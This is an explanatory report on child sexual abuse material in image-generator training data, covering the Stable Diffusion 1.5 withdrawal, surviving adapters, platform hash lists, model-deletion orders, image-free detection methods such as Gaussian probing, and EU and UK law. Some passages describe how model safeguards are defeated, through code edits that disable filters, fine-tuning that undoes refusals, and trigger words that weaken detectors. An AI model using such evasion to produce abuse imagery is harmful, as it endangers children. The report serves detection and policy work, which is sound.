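Withdrawing a model can also show that its publisher accepts responsibility, if the publisher gives the reason. A notice that the training data contained CSAM would have warned everyone who had built on version 1.5 that their own models had the same problem. The stated reason, "planned deprecation," indicated only that the model was old. Runway now states in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that its approach closely aligns with the child-safety principles that Thorn helped write. Harris and Willner read those principles as requiring platforms to remove models known to be trained on CSAM until they are rebuilt without it, so Runway had a clear reason to give.

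### Why derived models survive

A fully fine-tuned model contains a complete set of weights. It keeps working if the original disappears, and it still carries whatever the original learned from its training data. An adapter contains only a change to the weights. For each layer that it modifies, the software computes

W_new = W + BA

where W is the base model's matrix of weights and B and A are two much smaller matrices in the adapter file. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With the common adapter size known as rank 16, B and A together contain 32,000. The adapter is useless without W, so in principle withdrawing a base model could disable every adapter made for it.

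People have a reason to keep the base model online, because hobbyists who have made or collected adapters for version 1.5 need those exact weights. A clean replacement trained from scratch would probably not work with their files.

Harris and Willner found hundreds of derived models still available on one platform after Runway's withdrawal. Thorn reported in November 2024 that versions further trained on adult sexual content were still the most popular means of generating CSAM in dark-web communities devoted to child sexual abuse. Hobbyists and informal groups had made most of these versions, so Runway could not withdraw them. Thorn concludes that cleaning the original developers' data would have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists had taken the same care.

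Thorn's finding appeared less than three months after the withdrawal, and Thorn does not say how much of its evidence came from those months, so the finding is not a before-and-after test.

### Which base models hobbyists use

A more recent survey suggests that most hobbyists have switched from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to other models. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute collected the descriptions of 63,288 image-generation adapters on one large platform, as background to a method for screening adapters by their weights, in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. They could identify the base model for 98.1% of the adapters. Of those, 68.7% were for FLUX, a newer family of open models, 18.5% were for SDXL, and only 4.0%, or about 2,500, were for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

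This cannot be credited to the withdrawal, because the survey has no earlier figures for comparison and people had good reasons to switch to models that make better pictures. The survey also counts published adapters, not how much they are used, so an adapter with a million users counts the same as one with none. It leaves out fully fine-tuned models, where old weights survive most easily.

The survey also does not show which base models offenders use. People who make adapters for abuse have good reason to share them privately, and a platform that enforces its rules will have removed some of those uploaded openly. The 4.0% is compatible with Thorn's finding that offenders preferred version 1.5, because the two describe different groups, more than a year apart.

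Removing the remaining copies of version 1.5 would probably do little to prevent new abuse images, because offenders may have moved to newer models too, and those who still use it probably have their own copies. The strongest reason to remove the remaining copies is what the model was trained on.

### Platform rules and lists of banned models

Because so many copies and derived models come from third parties, much depends on the platforms that host them. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) describes how one large platform enforces its ban on models that generate CSAM:

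1. A user reports a model and supplies evidence that it produced the forbidden material.
2. If moderators confirm the report, they remove the model and add its file hash to an internal list.
3. The software blocks any later upload with the same hash.
4. Once a day, it also checks the models already on the platform against the list.

The first step is the weakest because the platform did not test models before hosting them and depended on users to find the bad ones. Users cannot legally confirm a suspicion by generating an illegal image, so the best evidence is likely to come from people who have come across such images or made them.

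The platform reported that in about a year it had removed 258 models made specifically to produce CSAM and stopped 380 attempts to upload such models. These figures are approximate. Thorn (2025), summarizing earlier reports, gives more than 400 stopped uploads for the same platform by October 2024, and a running total should not fall. Thorn did not verify the companies' numbers.

Thorn also keeps its own list, which other companies can use. In December 2023, Rebecca Portnoff proposed hashing misused models and said that nobody was doing it. By October 2024, Invoke, which makes image-generation software, was using Thorn's list to block uploads. It reported no matches on its hosted service in the period to April 2025, but this is weak evidence of how well the list works, because offenders may avoid a commercial service that monitors them. Invoke has no figures for the version of its software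 that people run on their own computers.

Thorn's list covers models that someone has optimised for abuse, for example by fine-tuning them on CSAM. A general-purpose base model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 does not belong on it, even though its training data contained CSAM. A platform that wanted to ban version 1.5 would need a separate rule and list.

Like cryptographic hashes of pictures, the lists also miss slightly modified copies. Kale and colleagues point out that changing a single weight among hundreds of millions gives the file a new hash, although the model behaves almost exactly as before. They call for model hashes that tolerate small changes, as perceptual hashes do for pictures.

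Such a hash would be harder to design for models than for pictures, because all models fine-tuned from the same base have much in common. A hash tolerant enough to recognise altered copies of a banned model might also match lawful models from the same family. That would help a platform that wanted to remove everything derived from version 1.5, but the platform would also delete a lot of ordinary work.

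Kale and colleagues also want platforms to agree on how to remove harmful models. Without common rules, a model that one platform bans can reappear on another. But building a shared list of harmful models carries legal and psychological risks, because finding them can mean visiting criminal sites.

The platform in Thorn's report has two other measures for models that stay up. It restricts some models to its own servers, where it can filter requests and outputs. This is a partial withdrawal, since users can still use the models there but new users cannot download the weights. The platform has also begun adding a form of concept erasure to models based on version 1.5, but by April 2025 it had done this for only one series.

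### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have sometimes made companies destroy models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, first did this in a 2019 case against the data firm Cambridge Analytica, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. CyberScoop counted five such cases up to a settlement with Amazon's camera company, Ring.

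The clearest example is Everalbum, a photo app that the FTC accused of using customers' pictures for face recognition without proper consent. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the settlement gave the company 90 days to delete any models "developed in whole or in part" with the data. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had done so. The order also imposed twenty years of reporting duties, according to Weil, another law firm.

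The reasoning is that a company should not profit from data it had no right to use. In a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum, FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In 2022 the FTC applied the same remedy to children's data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete the data and any models built from it.

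Because of the words "in whole or in part", a regulator dealing with a contaminated image generator would only have to prove that the developer had used abuse images in training, not that 1,000 of them among billions of images had changed what the model could do.

The legal basis is less certain. The FTC accused Everalbum and WW of mishandling their own customers' data. A developer who unknowingly scraped abuse images from the web has not deceived a customer in the same way, so the FTC would probably need a different argument.

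The larger difficulty is that an order like Everalbum's, if made against Runway, would not bind the millions of other people who may have version 1.5. Everalbum could destroy its models because it controlled them. The FTC would need a legal claim against each person who has the Runway file, and many live outside the United States. An order could make Runway delete its own copies and stop distributing them, but Runway has already ended its official distribution on Hugging Face. The order could also usefully require Runway to publish the hashes of the original files, ask platforms to remove copies and keep the weights out of new products.

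Orders against large platforms would be more practical, because there are few such platforms and they supply most of the copies that are easy to get. Harris and Willner want the law to require platforms to remove models known to be trained on CSAM. Such a law would make version 1.5 considerably harder for a casual user to find, though copies would still circulate privately.

Criminal law can apply to individuals who hold a copy. Once in force, Britain's new offence of possessing a model made or adapted to create CSAM would cover many versions that offenders have fine-tuned for that purpose. It probably would not cover Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself, which its developers made as a general-purpose image generator.

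## Can a model be tested without generating illegal images?

Developers usually test whether a model can produce something harmful by red-teaming it, which means writing requests meant to defeat its safeguards, looking at the results and fixing what went wrong. With CSAM, a test that succeeds creates an illegal image, and even a failed attempt may be a crime. Researchers have therefore developed methods that produce no images. So far these work on adapters, and they can't show whether a base model's training corpus was contaminated.

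### The law on testing

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes any attempt to generate CSAM as unlawful in the United States, even if the attempt fails and whatever the tester's intent. Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to let vetted institutions run such tests under secure conditions.

Britain has started to do this. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson proposed a defence for authorised testers, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Section 111 of the resulting act, in the UK government's published text, lets a minister create that defence by regulation. It covers two kinds of test:

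- whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material;
- whether a technology can be used to create such material, whatever its makers intended.

The minister can charge fees, attach conditions to an authorisation and withdraw it, and the regulations can make breaches punishable by a fine. The UK government has named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, so a British hotline may get a power that American hotlines lack. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it expects only a small number of organisations to be authorised. AISI is helping the Home Office design safeguards against leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing.

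Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only allows ministers to write the regulations. They do not appear to have made any yet, so a British developer who generated CSAM as a test would still have no defence under it. Once Britain's separate offence of possessing a model made or adapted to create CSAM takes effect, people who hold such a model will have a defence if they can prove they hold it to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

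The scheme is also voluntary, so developers who don't want to know what their models can do don't have to take part. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the scheme but said that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

Even with permission, testing by generation has practical limits. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one picture in 10,000 is illegal, a tester must generate about 30,000 pictures and find no illegal ones. The result holds only for the kinds of request that the tester tried. Someone also has to securely store or destroy any illegal images that the test produces.

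Scale is also a problem for platforms that host other people's models. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite one platform that reported hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month. Testing just 100,000 adapters a month, with 1,000 pictures each, would require generating 100 million pictures a month.

### Testing with a proxy concept

Most developers must either test with a proxy concept or not test at all. A good proxy is legal and resembles the illegal concept in the way that matters for the test. Researchers have used children wearing glasses to study how models combine concepts, and adult nudity to study unlearning. Other teams can repeat these tests and inspect the images.

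Nobody knows how to convert a proxy result into a result for CSAM. If a safeguard cuts the share of outputs showing the proxy from 20% to 2%, the model's ability to depict abuse may have fallen by the same factor, or it may hardly have changed. A test that uses glasses as the proxy understates the protection if the developer has trained the model to refuse sexual requests involving children, because it doesn't measure those refusals. It overstates the protection if the developer has tuned the safeguard on the proxy.

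Developers can also test the component capabilities separately. They can lawfully check whether a model can depict children in everyday scenes and, in most places, whether it can depict adult nudity. If it can do both, developers should assume it may be able to combine them. If it clearly can't do one of them, that is better evidence of safety than a low score on a combined proxy, at least until someone fine-tunes the model.

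Britain's authorised testers could make proxies much more useful by running a proxy test and the real one on the same models and publishing only each model's two failure rates. If the rates rose and fell together across a few dozen models, everyone else could use the proxy with some confidence.

An auditor can also examine the model's internal workings instead of its output. One earlier method did this without generating any images, but Suriyakumar and colleagues rejected it because it requires a small set of images of the target concept. For CSAM, the auditor would usually have to possess illegal material.

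### Gaussian probing

Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, wanted to detect whether someone had trained an adapter directly on CSAM. Their method, Gaussian probing, uses the random noise from which a diffusion model normally starts a picture:

1. The software loads the base model with the adapter and gives it random noise, without a written request.
2. It runs the usual noise-removing steps. At each step it records the activations, which are the numbers that the network computes internally, in a few chosen layers.
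3. It repeats this with fresh noise, up to 1,024 times, and averages the results.
4. A classifier trained on adapters of known types sorts the averages into harmless, adult sexual or CSAM.

In symbols, the method describes an adapter by

Φ = (1/mT) Σ_j Σ_t H_t(ν_j)

where ν_j is one of m noise samples, T is the number of steps and H_t is the list of activations at step t.

The method works because an adapter changes how the network responds even to noise. For small changes, the shift in the activations is roughly J·Δ, where Δ is the adapter's change to the weights and J measures how sensitive the activations are to each weight. A large change to weights that barely affect the activations therefore produces only a small shift.

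The software never converts the result into a viewable picture. But if it runs all the noise-removing steps, the result is a compressed picture that a decoder could display, so the claim that nothing has been generated depends on leaving out the decoding step. The researchers decided against tuning the noise to make the classifier more accurate, because tuned noise might steer a model towards CSAM and a court might treat the tuning as intent to generate it.

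### Separating content from training habits

The researchers first tested the method on adapters they could lawfully make. They trained about 1,000 on harmless pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the training settings at random. They had used Thorn's tools to remove suspected CSAM from the adult datasets. They acknowledged that images shared without the subjects' consent may have remained, and promised to delete these datasets and adapters on publication.

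For comparison, they also trained a classifier on a compressed version of the raw weights. On two of the three base models, it classified adapters trained on unfamiliar datasets better than Gaussian probing did. But it could also tell apart adapters trained on two different harmless datasets, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise particular datasets rather than pornography. On the same two base models, Gaussian probing was accurate when one dataset was harmless and the other pornographic, and close to guessing when both were of the same kind, which is what an auditor wants. On the third, SDXL, Gaussian probing seemed to pick up both pornography and differences between particular datasets.

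A second test used 1,118 SDXL adapters from a public platform. The adult adapters tended to be larger and trained at a higher learning rate, so a classifier could do well just by measuring how much an adapter changed the weights. The researchers removed this clue by rescaling the weights. They compared the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen adult adapter higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the rescaling, the raw-weights classifier fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

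### The test on real CSAM adapters

To test the method on its real target, the team needed adapters that offenders had specialised for CSAM. It got access through what it calls "authorized entities", which kept the adapters and all related data throughout. The researchers state that they never possessed or trained such adapters, and never accessed or generated CSAM. They don't name the entities or disclose how the entities obtained and verified the adapters, because such details could help someone find them.

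This secrecy is reasonable, but it means that outsiders can't check the labels or repeat the experiment.

Gaussian probing identified every CSAM adapter on all three base models. Because so few adapters were tested, the table also gives the lowest true recall consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence.

| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Recall | Lowest compatible recall | Harmless adapters flagged as CSAM |
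|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 100% | 85% | under 1% |
| SDXL | 34 | 100% | 92% | under 1% |
| FLUX | 74 | 100% | 96% | 4.21% |

The calculation assumes that the adapters are typical and independent of each other. If one offender made several of them, or if the authorities tend to find the more obvious ones, recall on new adapters could be lower. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the result as evidence that the groups can be separated under these conditions, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in practice.

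The false-positive rate may be higher on FLUX partly because the team used only four noise samples per adapter there, compared with 512 for the other two models. Computing and security constraints limited the number of samples. The higher rate matters in practice because FLUX was by far the most common base model in AISI's survey of adapters.

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 FLUX adapters, of which 100 are specialised for CSAM (an invented figure). With a false positive rate of 4.21%, the classifier would flag about 4,200 harmless adapters along with the 100 illegal ones, so roughly one flag in 43 would be correct. At 1%, it would be one in 11. Both shares are far higher than a classifier achieves on a web corpus, where illegal items are probably much rarer. The platform can also hold back a flagged adapter while someone reviews it, so a false flag only delays an innocent uploader.

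The reviewer still can't check a flagged adapter by generating a picture. The classifier also flagged about 2% to 4% of the adult adapters as CSAM, and the researchers don't know how many of these were mistakes, because some may really have had CSAM in their training data. A platform would have to rely on other evidence, such as the adapter's description, or refer the case to the police.

### Reading the weights directly

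Africa and colleagues at AISI developed a method that doesn't run the model. It uses only the adapter's change to each layer, the matrix BA, and extracts that matrix's leading left singular vector.

Suppose, for example, that a layer takes in two numbers and outputs two, and the adapter's change to it is a matrix with the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). If the input is (1, 0), the adapter adds (3, 4) to the output. If it is (0, 1), the adapter adds nothing. The adapter therefore responds only to the first number and always changes the output in the same direction. Scaled to length 1, that direction is (0.6, 0.8), which is the leading left singular vector, u₁. Doubling the adapter's strength would change the added amount to (6, 8) but leave u₁ the same.

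A real adapter does several things at once, and any such matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts,

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the strongest first. In each part, v is the input that triggers the change, σ is its strength and u is what the adapter adds to the output. An adapter trained on one subject has to keep adding that subject to the picture, so u₁ should depend mainly on the subject and much less on the trigger or the strength. The software joins the u₁ vectors from 16 layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 into a list of 12,480 numbers and gives it to a simple classifier. This takes no graphics processor.

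The team had no CSAM adapters, so it used apparent age as a proxy. It trained 300 adapters on computer-generated faces of children, youths or adults, all from one dataset so that the classifier could not rely on differences in picture quality between collections. The classifier told the three groups apart with an average AUROC of 0.993 over three comparisons, each of one group with the other two. This doesn't mean that 99.3% of its decisions were right. Gaussian probing, which Africa and colleagues ran on the same adapters, scored 0.967.

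Gaussian probing scored slightly higher, at 0.986 to 0.976, on a broader set of 957 adapters covering seven kinds of subject, including birds, textures and faces. Combining the two methods scored at least 0.993, so each detects something the other misses. A platform could run the test that needs less computation on every upload and Gaussian probing on the doubtful cases, although nobody has tested this.

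A detector for age should also not confidently assign an age group to an adapter trained on an unrelated subject, such as birds. Africa and colleagues applied theirs to 627 adapters on unrelated subjects, and it never assigned an age group with more than 70% confidence. In another test, they trained 60 adapters to show the learned age group only when given a particular trigger word. The AUROC fell to 0.83 overall but was still 0.96 for children. The team found two further techniques that were moderately effective at evading the method, and withheld the details.

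### What a flag for age means

An adapter that a parent lawfully trains on family photographs should get a high score from the age detector, because it detects children but not sexual content. To find harmful adapters, a platform would have to combine it with a detector for sexual content. Africa and colleagues have not tested whether either detector still works when an offender trains an adapter on both kinds of content at once. They suggest using the scores to decide which adapters to review first.

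Gaussian probing has worked on real CSAM adapters, but almost nobody can repeat the experiment. The AISI method is easy to repeat, though it has been tested only on harmless adapters. The authorized entities could help by running the AISI detector on the same 126 CSAM adapters, without giving the files to anyone.

The AISI method would probably be quicker to adapt to a new base model. Both methods need a separate classifier for each base model. For Gaussian probing as tested, that means waiting until offenders have made CSAM adapters for the new model and the authorities have found enough of them. With the AISI method, a platform could train harmless adapters for the new model on the day of its release.

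### Why neither method reveals a contaminated corpus

Both methods detect what someone added to a base model by training an adapter. A landscape adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 should pass both tests, and rightly so, but it still runs on weights trained on a contaminated corpus.

The same idea would be much harder to apply to a base model. An adapter file contains only the changes to a base model's weights, and a typical adapter in the platform sample was trained on a few hundred pictures, usually chosen for one purpose. A base model has no earlier trained version to compare with, and any abuse images are a tiny share of its training data.

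A classifier would also need to learn from dozens of base models known to be contaminated and dozens of similar ones known to be clean. Training 100 models would cost about $63 million in computing if each cost as much as Alibaba's Z-Image. Smaller models would be cheaper, but almost anyone who trained the contaminated half would be committing a crime, whatever the models' size. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave base models to future work, where they expect scale and the shortage of labelled examples to be greater obstacles.

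## What follows for decisions to release open weights?

No test can yet show from a base model's weights whether its training corpus contained CSAM, so the developer has to check the corpus. How much of the damage the developer can then repair depends on who already has the weights.

### One discovery at three points in a model's life

A hypothetical company has trained a 6-billion-parameter image generator on 2 billion scraped pictures, and a hotline confirms that 300 of them are known CSAM. No matter when the company learns this, it has to remove the files from its corpus, and it can give the hotline their source addresses so that websites take the originals down. Its options for the model itself depend on when it learns.

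If the company has not released the model, it holds every copy of the weights and can act without anyone else's agreement. It can search the corpus again for altered copies and neighbours of the 300 pictures, delete what it finds and retrain, or it can scrap the model. Retraining would cost about $628,000 in computing, based on the cost of training Alibaba's Z-Image.

If the model already runs as a hosted service, the company still has the only copy of the weights, but it can't recall the pictures users have generated. The company can suspend the service, or keep it running behind stricter filters while retraining, and then replace the model for every user at once. It can also search its records for attempts to produce CSAM, report them and close the accounts. Some hosted services let customers fine-tune the model, as Creţu and colleagues note, and those customers would have to repeat the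 fine-tuning on the new weights.

A company that has released a model's weights can stop distributing them, publish a retrained version and explain what was wrong with the old one, but it can't make anyone switch. After Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, a copy was back on the same platform within nine days. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that no central authority can restrict the use of a model once people have downloaded it.

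The table shows who controls each remedy.

| Remedy | Before release | Hosted service | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the images and have websites remove them | Developer, hotline and websites | Developer, hotline and websites | Developer, hotline and websites |
| Move users to a retrained model | Not needed | Developer | Each user |
| Filter requests and outputs | Not needed | Developer | Whoever runs the copy |
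| Limit attempts and close accounts | Not needed | Developer | Nobody, for copies on private computers |
| Delete the old weights | Developer | Developer | Platforms and everyone else with a copy |

Hotlines keep adding to their lists of verified illegal images, so some of the illegal images in a corpus will be identified only after launch. A company that intends to publish its weights could first run the model as a service for six months, then check the corpus against the updated lists and publish only if nothing new turns up. This would still miss any images the hotlines verified later. A university group that can't afford to run a service could wait and check again before publishing.

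### The case for restriction

The IWF supports its call for binding law with its own counts. It identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). At that pace, the 2026 total would be 2.8 times the 2025 total. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the IWF recorded age and gender.

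IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a slightly different figure for 2025, 4,586 realistic images, which would make the increase 38% instead of 40%. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives 8,029 for images and videos together, so there must have been about 3,440 videos.

The British helpline Report Remove received 420 reports from children about suspected faked images of themselves in the first half of 2026, up from 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*.

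These numbers show that the problem is growing, but not which models are responsible. They also depend on where the IWF looks and how many children know about the helpline. They are still a better basis for policy than the 440,000 reports of AI-generated material that Kale and colleagues cite for the first half of 2025, because most AI-related reports to NCMEC in those months came from Amazon and concerned training data.

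IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* calls for a legal requirement that AI products be safe by design and for a ban on nudification tools, which turn pictures of clothed people into nude ones. Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, wants companies to build "tools which cannot be abused this way" (quoted in bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). Taken literally, her standard would rule out almost every open image generator that can draw people, so a usable law needs a standard that some useful model could meet.

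Creţu and colleagues offer a way to set one, by asking how long a determined person would need. They consider a model secure against a given method of misuse if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time it takes to modify the model, t₂ is the time it takes to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts needed to succeed with a chosen probability. The developer chooses t_max, for example 20 years.

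In a hosted service that doesn't offer fine-tuning, t₁ is zero because users can't modify the weights, so only Q matters. If each attempt took 10 seconds, 20 years would allow about 63 million attempts. For a 95% chance of at least one success, Q is about 3 divided by the success rate per attempt, so the service would meet the standard if fewer than about one attempt in 21 million succeeded. This is demanding, but the operator can also close the account after a few suspicious requests.

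When the weights are open, someone can modify the model before using it, so a low success rate in the published version gives little protection. Creţu and colleagues say t₁ would have to approach the effort of training a model from scratch, but in practice fine-tuning takes less than an hour.

Users can also remove the publisher's other safeguards. Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that small changes to the code can switch off a built-in filter, and Kale and colleagues add that further training easily reverses a model's learned refusals. Someone who runs a model offline leaves no record with a company that could report them.

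### Can filtering make a model resist tampering?

Some research on language models suggests that careful filtering of training data can protect open-weight models. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models given safeguards only after training, and filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks.

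Ó Ciardha and colleagues, discussing image generators, cite this result as evidence that cleaning training data makes models harder to tamper with. But the direct evidence on images is much weaker. When Creţu and colleagues tested filtered image generators, fine-tuning undid the protection.

The difference probably comes from what the models have to relearn. Expert knowledge of biology consists of many separate facts, and learning some of them does not supply the rest. A model trained on millions of images of adults has already learned most of what it needs to draw a child, such as faces, skin, clothing and how bodies move. One experiment tested knowledge and the other tested pictures, so they can't show how much easier it is to tamper with image models.

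O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the request. An image editor similarly changes a photograph that the user uploads. Removing children from the training data may therefore do little to protect a child whose photograph someone uploads, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Researchers have also tried to build models that break down when someone fine-tunes them for a harmful purpose. For CSAM, Kale and colleagues see two obstacles. The model would have to resist training on children and adult sexual content together while still allowing training on either one alone, a problem that researchers have hardly explored. Many existing methods also require the developer to train on the material they are meant to block. Kale and colleagues therefore suggest that developers do this work with hotlines or the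 police.

### The case for openness

The best argument for openness is that outsiders can check what is public. Thiel's team could search LAION-5B because LAION had published the list of links with captions, hashes and safety tags. Only a company and those it lets in can search a corpus kept on the company's own disks. Outsiders know Amazon's figures, for example, only because Amazon reported them.

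One argument for publishing a training corpus, or at least a list of its contents, is that outsiders can then compare its pictures with a hotline's list of known CSAM. Many developers publish only the weights, so outsiders can study how the model behaves but can't make that comparison. A company could instead publish the hashes of its training files and keep the weights private. This would let a hotline look for known CSAM without giving anyone a model to modify.

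What the makers of open models disclose about filtering is limited:

- Black Forest Labs states in its model card for FLUX.1 Kontext (2025) that it filtered several categories of sexual and other unsafe content from the data for the main training run. It also worked with the IWF to remove known CSAM from the data for later training, and used further fine-tuning to make abuse harder.
- Alibaba's technical report on Qwen-Image (2025) describes a filter for sexual, violent and other offensive pictures, as one of many steps that mostly concern picture quality.
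- Alibaba's technical report on Wan (2025), a family of video generators, describes an internal safety model that scores the training data for unsafe content so that the developers can discard the worst.

FLUX.1 Kontext's model card is the most useful of the three because it mentions CSAM and names a hotline. A general filter for sexual content can remove many abuse images without anyone identifying or reporting them. None of the three descriptions lets an outsider work out how many illegal images the developer found or how many the filter missed. Kale and colleagues observe that developers typically describe their safety measures only in general terms. Developers of open models disclose no more about these measures than companies that keep their weights private.

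Another argument for openness is that keeping the weights private doesn't prevent abuse. In late December 2025, X began letting users edit pictures with Grok in one click. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over the next 11 days. According to CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appear to show children.

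The second estimate is based on only 101 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH included people in swimwear and underwear and avoided reviewing anything that might be illegal, so the estimate isn't a count of CSAM and can't be compared with the IWF's 6,310. But it shows how quickly a hosted service can cause harm if its operator makes misuse easy.

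The same episode also shows that publishers of open weights give up the ability to impose new restrictions on every user. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and five days later added technical restrictions on undressing people. This was late, and CCDH's figures stop before the technical restrictions began, so they don't measure how well these worked. But the restrictions applied to everyone who used the service.

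### What a new release adds

Older models without much filtering are still easy to download. A developer might therefore argue that one more open model makes little difference. The relevant quantity is the marginal risk, or

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

Harm that offenders would have caused with older models counts on both sides and cancels out.

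This argument is reasonable for a new model that does roughly what existing open models do. It is weaker for one that makes better pictures, keeps a person's face more consistent or produces video. The existence of a 2022 image generator is very little evidence of how risky it would be to publish a much better video generator. Ó Ciardha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that video generators were still at an early stage and that making their misuse harder should be a priority.

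People also make adapters, guides and software for popular models such as FLUX, which makes the models easier for everyone to use. A developer should therefore estimate what people will build on a model within a year or two, as well as what it can do at release. If every developer compares its model only with the previous release, each step can look small while the total grows.

A release can also reduce harm. If hobbyists switch from a model trained on CSAM to one trained on a carefully checked corpus, fewer people will be using a product made partly from photographs of abuse. If the new model is also less likely to produce illegal pictures by accident, it would help users who want lawful ones, but nobody has measured either effect.

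Marginal risk is a poor guide to whether a training corpus should be checked for illegal images. A victim whose photograph is in the new corpus is no better off because an older model used it too, so the case for checking is just as strong when many open models already exist.

### The European ban

On 2 December 2026 a new ban took effect under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, as European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. It covers systems that generate CSAM and systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider may not put a system on the market in either of two cases:

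- Generating such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Generating it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second case is the important one for general-purpose image generators. The regulation's introductory text lists data cleaning among the possible safeguards, alongside refusal training, filters and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, advises providers of image, video and audio models to prioritize filtering training data.

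How the ban applies to open weights will depend largely on the meaning of "significant technical modification". Deleting a few lines of code that run a filter is hardly significant, so a publisher probably can't rely on such a filter. Fine-tuning is a harder case. It changes the weights, which sounds significant, but it takes under an hour, and web services now do it for people who can't write code. If regulators decide that ordinary fine-tuning isn't significant, few open image generators could meet the standard with current methods.

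The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs something like a user interface, so some publishers may argue that the ban doesn't cover them. But the regulation's introductory text mentions open-source releases when it discusses what a provider must do after people get round its safeguards, so lawmakers clearly had them in mind. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not permit prohibited practices.

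The passage on open-source releases also reduces what a provider must do after release. If people bypass the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. The provider of a hosted service can reasonably be expected to fix the fault for everyone, but a publisher of weights can do much less, so its safeguards before release matter more.

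The ban applies to what a system can produce, regardless of its training data. It could therefore cover a model trained on a clean corpus if the model can produce banned images by combining concepts it learned separately. It might not cover a model trained on a contaminated corpus if the safeguards were good enough, but the developer would still be subject to criminal law on possessing the images.

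*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower amount applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000. Generators must also mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. This could help police tell new photographs of abuse from generated images, but people who run open weights themselves may be able to remove the marking. Kale and colleagues therefore want researchers to build open models whose quality collapses if someone fine-tunes them to remove the marking.

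Enforcement is just beginning. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, a day after the ban began to apply, that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. That is too soon to judge the law, but it shows that a ban alone doesn't remove anything. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU's AI Office enforces the rules when the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, and it can inspect premises and impose fines. National authorities would generally be responsible for enforcement when a small company builds an app on someone else's open model.

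The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban; the EU's member governments and the European Parliament added it during negotiations in 2026. The digital-rights network EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. This may help explain why the wording leaves so much unsettled for open models.

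### British and American law

Britain has taken a narrower approach, with a new offence, not yet in force in August 2026, aimed at people who specialise models for abuse. A company that publishes a general-purpose generator with weak safeguards would probably not commit this offence, which is one reason the IWF wants a separate duty to make products safe by design.

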